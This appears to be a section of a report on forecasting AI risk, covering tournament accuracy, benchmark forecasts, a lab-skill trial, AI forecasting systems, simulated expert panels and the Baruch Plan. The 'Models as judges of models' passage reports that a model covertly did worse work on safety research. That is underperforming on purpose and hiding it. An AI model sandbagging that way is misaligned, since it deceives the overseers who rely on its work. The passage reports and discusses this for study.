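Superforecasters in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. To see whether accuracy so far could help settle the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

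One possible reason is that predicting the next three years and judging the next 75 are different skills. Another is that 38 questions measure skill too roughly to reveal a link. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and views on risk is 0.3, but the correlation between skill and scores on these questions is only 0.5. The correlation between scores and views would then be about 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time.

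The forecasting record on these questions supports neither the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate nor the experts' 3%, although the experts did do better on AI. The two groups disagree mostly about how dangerous human-level AI would be, and someone can forecast benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about that.

A minister with no reason to prefer either group might give them equal weight. The ordinary average of the two figures is 1.7%, and the geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 1.1%. Both are several times the superforecasters' figure, so such a minister should worry considerably more than the typical superforecaster.

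More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction, but they will not test forecasts for the 70 years after 2030.

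### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants had to forecast three years ahead. Forecasters who had a shorter period to predict and followed AI closely did better. Epoch AI and two other groups reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, which are part of a project that explains AI progress. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction.

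| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

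The median forecast was very close on the RE-Bench and FrontierMath benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI also calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it based that on a result of 66.3%. The forecast was nearly 13 points below the corrected figure.

Some forecasters misjudged Cybench scores because they relied on how hard the exercises looked instead of extending the trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would draw scrutiny. They were predicting what companies would publish as well as what AI could do, which is a problem with any question that relies on companies to report their own results.

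The survey also let people give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. For the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% did. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had shown people an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but applying the same growth to the correct figure would still have produced a forecast of only about $22 billion.

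The forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. This is a second case in which short-run results don't support either side of a long-run argument. As Epoch AI points out, a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of when machines will replace workers.

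The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", but OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much AI helps non-experts. It is plausible that they underestimated how much knowledge AI gives non-experts. But some companies tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger, so such a rating is weak evidence of what a novice can do in a laboratory.

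### Guessing the result of a laboratory trial

Active Site's trial measured laboratory skill directly, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions before the results were known. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people what share of novices would complete all three core tasks with the internet alone, and what share would do so if they also had AI. These were the median answers:

| | Internet only | With AI |
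|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for the AI group was the clearest mistake. At the forecast success rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 novices with AI would have succeeded, but only four did. The forecast for the internet group was much closer. At the forecast rate of 12%, nine novices would have succeeded on average, and five did.

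Superforecasters were the most accurate on both figures, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and few of the differences between them would be statistically significant.

The virologists also came closest to the trial's estimate of AI's relative effect. The trial estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 0.79. The virologists' median answers imply a factor of 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample. However, the trial was too small to rule out even the factor of 2.25.

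After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk of a large outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, so the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their first estimate was somewhat lower than everyone else's, but the difference was tiny compared with the spread of estimates, which ranged from 0.005% to 1% across the middle half of the sample.

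The estimates were also much closer together the second time. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence builds consensus. But participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group, as people can in a Delphi study.

After the trial's result surprised them, the forecasters expected AI to make little difference for years. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis suggests that newer models make fewer of the mistakes that misled participants.

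### High scores and smaller effects

Forecasters in 2022 underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, while those in 2025 overestimated its performance in the laboratory. People may underestimate both how fast AI learns to answer well-defined questions and how much a practical job involves beyond that, which would explain both errors.

Some evidence from 2026 fits this account. When METR tried AI models on tasks that call for judgement, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete in that work 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts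 implied.

Forecasters do not always overestimate AI's practical effects. A group that expected unusually rapid progress still forecast only about half of actual AI revenue, although customers can pay for AI before they have worked out how to get much from it. The strongest evidence that forecasters do overestimate practical effects comes from one trial in which nine people succeeded. It is therefore safer to forecast benchmark scores and practical effects separately, and not to infer a rise in risk from a rise in scores.

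### The expert panel and METR's time horizon

Few of the questions the institute has put to LEAP, its standing panel, have reached their resolution dates, but outcomes have already passed some of the forecasts. One of these forecasts was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast. If the horizon kept doubling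 every four to seven months, the range the UN's scientific panel gave, it would reach about 7 to 12 hours by the end of December.

Individual specialists have also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the survey of forecasts for 2025 and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon at 50% success would rise from about 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

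These comparisons are less exact than they look because the measure has become unreliable. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66. Even if the horizon doubled every four months, it would take over a year to grow from the lower figure to the upper. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it has tasks the model fails, and that it was running out of them. In January 2026, METR had already raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228 tasks in total (METR, 2026).

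Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a forecaster extends a straight line through all these points, the forecast's accuracy may be a poor guide to how sound the reasoning was.

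In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anyone scoring the April forecasts may therefore have to decide which version of the test those forecasts were about.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the small print

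In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of experts put the 2040 figure below 30%, and another quarter above 81%.

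On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and is on the Clay Institute's list. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified it the next day. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a paper on a second problem from the list, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

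Few people had expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) notes that some forecasters had thought it would remain unproven until 2035. A month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. LEAP panellists who gave low probabilities had argued that such problems require deep new concepts, which AI could not produce. Those who gave high probabilities often relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. This second group was right about the pace, though the Riemann proof came from a rival company.

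LEAP's forecasts may nevertheless score well because of how the institute wrote the question. Under Murphy and colleagues' rules, the answer is no unless there is a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made it without AI.

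The Clay Institute is slow by design. Before it considers a prize, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Even if a journal had printed the proof on the day Alpöge released it, the two years would end in November 2028. These are the median expert's Brier scores for each possible answer:

| Deadline | Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
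|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The panel will probably earn an excellent score of 0.01 on the 2027 question, although AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis 13 months before the deadline. The question requires a report of a solution and does not mention a prize, so an early statement from the Clay Institute might still count, but the institute has not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof historic but also said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

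Some forecasters had anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains that he cut his forecast for 2027 to 2% after finding the two-year rule. That figure was a judgement about the Clay Institute's procedures, and reading it as a judgement about AI would have been misleading. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

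It is also unclear what the rest of the panel believed, because some experts may have missed the two-year rule. An expert who answered 20% for 2030 was giving a proof roughly a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if they knew the rule, or by the end of 2030 if they had missed it. Either way, the proof arrived earlier than the median expert thought likely. The 60% for 2040 was still not a bad forecast, since it was above 50%, but the panel expected the proof too late.

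### A government restriction that did not count

The two-year rule will probably only delay a yes resolution, but the terms of another question excluded a relevant event. LEAP's panel gave even odds that a major government would restrict an AI system's first release by 2030. The US export-control directive of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, but the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that it did not count because both had already been released.

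The ruling follows the wording, and an institute that changed its criteria afterwards could not score anyone fairly. But the directive would matter a great deal to a company planning its next product, because it cut off some of the company's customers overnight. The median expert had estimated only a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028. Some panellists expected one late because governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may publish it. The government did restrict use, as they had predicted, but it did so in June, much earlier than they expected.

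OpenAI's risk ratings caused a similar problem in the survey for 2025. Forecasters gave a 40% chance that the company would raise its rating for persuasion, the risk that AI manipulates people's opinions. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, although AI could still persuade people, so nobody could score the forecast.

Question-writers could ask forecasters for the probability of a narrow event, such as a government blocking a first release, and of a broader one, such as any binding order that limits who may use a leading model. The gap between the two answers would show readers how much the forecast depends on the definition. The broader question would be harder to score because someone would have to decide, for example, whether a company that delays a release at a government's request has received an order.

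## AI systems as forecasters of AI risk

According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. At that price, a government could ask hundreds of questions about AI risk and repeat them every week, though it is less clear whether it should rely on the answers.

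### How a language model makes a forecast

Anyone can type a question into a chatbot and ask for a probability, but the best systems do more. They typically work like this:

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each.
2. The system collects news and data, and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.
3. A model reads the material, reasons about it and gives a probability.
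4. The system repeats the process several times, often with models from different companies.
5. It takes the median of the answers, or has another model read all the reasoning and settle on a figure.

For the third step, the forecasting platform Metaculus gives its own bots standard instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "yes" and "no". It also tells them that the world usually changes slowly.

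Taking the median of repeated runs protects against occasional mistakes, because one stray answer hardly moves it. Repetition doesn't help if every run makes the same mistake, and searching the news can cause such mistakes. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes topics on which news made forecasts worse, because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events or stopped applying the question's definitions.

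### ForecastBench and the parity result

Researchers can't easily test AI forecasters on past events, because the models may have read about the outcomes in training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. On 27% of them, all three were right and almost certain, which suggests they had already seen the answers.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids this problem by using only questions about future events. It has a new set of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Software uses regularly updated data to generate half of them, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a certain period. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come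 from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

People and AI systems answer different sets of questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the score that the market price would have earned. If the market gives an event 70%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens, the adjusted score is

(0.8 − 1)² − (0.7 − 1)² = 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05

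A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. On the other questions, the institute estimates difficulty from how well everyone did.

In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 overall and the best model 0.101 (lower is better), and Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. But in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. For Cassi's system the P value was 0.41, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers the results better evidence of parity than of AI being ahead.

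### Which objections still stand

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate.

A Metaculus tournament in early 2026 answers much of this objection, because it compared bots with people forecasting at the same time. Ten professional forecasters and the leading bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts and scored the bots against the professionals, with zero meaning equal accuracy and negative scores meaning the professionals were more accurate. The bots scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the previous comparison, in 2025.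 Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and a human team that debated each question might have done better still.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, which ForecastBench includes with its market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries were significantly less accurate than the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to clearly beating it. Good Judgment therefore seems right about most AI systems, but probably not about the best one.

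The company's third objection is that many questions suit machines. Even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, depend on data that a computer can easily look up, whereas decision-makers more often ask about new situations with little data. The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and AI, partly addresses this objection because it included questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours.

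But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes such wins as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

No result so far resolves the objection about short horizons, which is the most important objection for AI risk, where the main questions concern 2050 or 2100. The cup covered four months. ForecastBench includes some questions about events years away, but forecasts on them can't be scored until the events happen or the deadlines pass.

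### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless thinks AI forecasts of these risks are worth having. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and takes at most one from each model family. At launch they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute repeats this weekly and publishes the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

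The table compares the first forecasts with those of experts on LEAP, the institute's human panel, who had answered similar questions in May and June. "Catastrophe" here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Catastrophe | Deadline | AIRO's models | LEAP's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI | 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI | 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
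| From any cause | 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause | 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts differ from the experts' mostly on AI. Subtracting the AI figure for 2050 from the figure for all causes leaves roughly 2.5 points for the models and 2.2 for the experts, although medians don't subtract exactly. The models' higher forecasts are therefore not simply the result of overestimating every danger.

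For 2050, the four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two must average 6%, so both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models were fairly close together, while Opus 5 was closer to the human experts.

AIRO also links risk to AI's abilities. The models' median forecast for the highest score on the capabilities index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a high score that it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. This forecast is conditional, not causal, because a high score would also be a sign that AI was progressing faster than expected in general.

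The parity result doesn't apply directly to AIRO, because specialised forecasting systems achieved it, while AIRO uses general-purpose models with a search tool. Harford reports in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* that superforecasters scored 68.9 in September on ForecastBench's accuracy index, where higher is better, compared with 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the public. Ordinary language models scored just over 61. AIRO's models are newer than many of these and can search, so they are probably more accurate than that score suggests. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

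The weekly median can change when a new model enters the top four, even if nothing has happened in the world. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a change came from the switch.

### Panels of simulated experts

AI can also replace the experts in a Delphi study. SaferAI used simulated experts for eight of its nine cyberattack models because it couldn't find enough people. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, first released February 2026) tested how well this works.

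Lorenz and Fritz gave a language model five roles, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. In each role, the model made a separate estimate and gave reasons. Another model summarised the answers without attributing them, and the first model then revised its answer in each role. Nobody knows the true value of most quantities in a risk model, so they checked the method in three indirect ways.

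First, they used three cybersecurity benchmarks with known success rates for many AI systems. They hid one success rate at a time and asked models to estimate it from the others. The estimates of the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true figures and were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the other systems' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

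Second, they withheld the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, and the estimates became little better than noise. This shows that the model uses the evidence it gets, but also that its accuracy came largely from recognising well-known AI systems. Nobody has a comparable list of known cases for a future catastrophe.

Third, they repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with AI's help, and the panels' answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's answers were within 5 points of one panel's on average. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated experts came close to the human medians for probabilities, but less so for open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers. In a study of melting ice sheets, the simulated experts' estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong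 warming were about half the human experts' figure. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

Agreement with human experts does not prove accuracy, especially when the human panels disagree with each other. The more practical advantage of a simulated panel is that researchers can question it again, whereas a human panel would have to be reconvened. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts multiplied a typical ransom of $550,000 by 30%, the share of victims who pay, although the question concerned only those who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median.

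The five roles added little variety. In the first round, answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the simulated experts saw the summary, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. The narrow final range greatly understates the real uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round answers and at disagreement between models instead.

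### Rare, distant and conditional events

Good scores on ForecastBench are weak evidence that a system can forecast rare events accurately, because Brier scores hardly penalise errors in small probabilities. Forecasting 6% when the true chance is 2% worsens the score by only 0.0016 points on average, less than a twelfth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in 2025. A system could therefore match superforecasters on the benchmark and still overestimate every small risk by a factor of three, which is also the ratio of AIRO's forecast for 2050 to LEAP's.

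More capable models can be worse at distant forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about 30 models data that accelerate and may then suddenly reverse, including 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962. Models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index made better forecasts two weeks ahead (rank correlation 0.64) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The more capable models detected the growth but extended it too far, so the top of their forecast range was much too high. The same happened with Covid-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, but not with artificial data that grew steadily before a crash.

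In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had data from Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s. Its written reasoning mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its forecasts followed the trend anyway. Its middle estimates were roughly seven million times too high.

This matters for AIRO, which chooses its models by their scores on the same index. Merrill and colleagues found no such failure when they scored yes-or-no forecasts at ordinary thresholds. AIRO also asks yes-or-no questions, but the death of a tenth of humanity is an extreme threshold, where a model that extends growth too far can still go wrong. Suppose measles cases have been rising quickly and will peak at 1,000 a week. Such a model can be right that cases will pass 500, yet give perhaps a 10% chance that they will pass 500,000, when the chance should be close to zero. If AIRO's models extend AI's rapid growth in the same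 way, their figures will be too high. However, Merrill and colleagues mostly gave the models bare numbers and little room to reason, and telling them what the data were sometimes helped.

The record on AI progress suggests an error in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November, Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress would probably underestimate the risk too. Nobody knows which error is larger, so readers can't correct AIRO's figures simply by raising or lowering them.

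According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional forecasts in about late 2025 and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The institute's staff expect gradual improvement and believe that AI still trails the best superforecasters. They also said that telling a model to assume rapid AI progress doesn't work well, because the model raises every AI-related number without working out what would follow. AIRO's factor of 1.42 could partly reflect this tendency.

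The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what the change causes, then compare the results with a model's conditional and causal forecasts. Success in the game wouldn't prove that a model can judge a real licensing law, but failure would be a strong reason not to rely on the model for that.

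### Four models, or one with noise

Combining forecasts helps because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes may not cancel. Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in research on human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

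n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Four models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.5 for four people with a correlation of 0.2. A thousand models with the same 0.77 correlation would be equivalent to only 1.3.

The 0.77 correlation is probably too high for this purpose. If every forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, they all err in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Spiro's models were also older and could not search. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports error correlations of about 0.65 between 15 small models that estimated fixed quantities. Surprising outcomes can't raise the correlation in that task, and faulty answer keys explained little of it.

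*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer, so using better models may not make forecasts more independent. AIRO uses four of the most capable models, from only two companies. The agreement between three of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate research teams. A strong model from a third developer might add more than another from OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it scored slightly lower. However, adding more models doesn't always help, since Metaculus found that teams of more than about ten bots did worse as weaker ones joined.

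### Models as judges of models

AI models' forecasts of AI risk may also be less trustworthy than their forecasts of measles, because the models are assessing systems like themselves and the companies that train them have an interest in how governments see the danger. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, one of AIRO's four models, had covertly done worse work on some safety research. The same model gave AIRO's highest estimate for 2050, so it doesn't obviously play down the risk, but nobody knows what its estimate should have been.

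Readers can check the sources and arithmetic in the explanation a model submits with its forecast, but a model can argue persuasively for a poor forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns against treating a longer explanation as a sign of a better forecast.

Researchers could test directly for bias by telling a model in a random half of its runs that its forecast will influence AI regulation, telling it in the other half that it won't, and comparing the answers. They could also use AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents over the next few months, which can be scored much sooner than the forecasts for 2050. If a model's forecasts were accurate for other accidents but consistently too low for those involving AI, governments would have good reason to distrust its long-run forecasts as well.

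## Historical case studies and simulated crises

To learn how officials would behave in a crisis or which agreements rival states might accept, some researchers study how governments handled earlier technologies. Others give people an invented crisis and record what they decide. Forecasts and risk models quantify events but rarely cover these questions.

### From a past case to a claim about AI

To draw a conclusion about AI from history, a researcher has to choose a case, work out why it ended as it did, and argue that the same causes would apply to AI.

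To work out the cause, researchers look for traces that a proposed explanation would have left. If a treaty failed because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, the minutes should record arguments about inspections before the talks collapsed. If those arguments began only afterwards, inspections were probably an excuse.

The choice of cases can mislead even a careful historian. Suppose the two sides deeply distrusted each other in nine of ten failed arms negotiations, and also in nine of ten successful ones. Distrust then doesn't explain why some failed, but a historian who studied only the failures might conclude that it does. Studying only successes can mislead in the same way. Scientists campaigned unsuccessfully in 1946 for international control of atomic energy, so their campaign for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests isn't enough to show that such campaigns produce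 treaties.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Historians have studied the episode closely, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews it for lessons about AI. Zaidi and Dafoe chose it because it is a rare case in which influential people seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on a powerful new technology.

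The first detailed version came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so it proposed a United Nations body that would own all uranium mines and carry out every activity with military uses. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain too much if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

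Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had appointed as negotiator, made the plan tougher. On 14 June he told the other delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly with an atomic attack. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would reveal nothing comparable at that stage.

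Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. He also proposed keeping the veto. That December, ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan failed

One obstacle was the order of concessions. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies, and that the Americans wanted it to reveal both before they decided whether to continue negotiating.

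Inspection created a deeper problem. Let a be the least access that inspectors need to catch cheating, and b the most access that a state will tolerate. An agreement is possible only if

a ≤ b

American officials needed enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme, but Soviet leaders feared that much access would show the Americans which sites to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied both.

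Neither government wanted an agreement enough to overcome this. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Baruch made matters worse by rewriting the committee's plan, partly out of vanity, and making the veto his main issue, although critics pointed out that other states could go to war against a violator whatever the Security Council decided.

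Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. They think only very different circumstances, such as equal military power or Stalin's death in 1945, could have. This conclusion depends a lot on what Stalin would have accepted, and they acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Gromyko, at least, said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

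### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe draw their lessons from the many decisions within the episode rather than from its ending, because the plan's failure is a single case and one shock could have changed the outcome. They infer that a radical proposal can become official policy when a technology frightens people enough, and that hard-headed officials may support it, though often briefly or cynically. They also expect secrecy, domestic politics and muddle to shape policy more than any grand strategy.

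They list many ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, it already has great economic value, and its dangers are harder to see than those of the atomic bomb, which had destroyed two cities. Whether a lesson applies to AI depends on whether it relies on one of these differences. The conflict between a and b doesn't depend on who owns the technology, so it should also arise between states that want to inspect each other's AI projects. The American offer is a weaker precedent because Truman's government owned the bombs it proposed to hand over, while a government today would have to take AI systems from companies or persuade them to cooperate.

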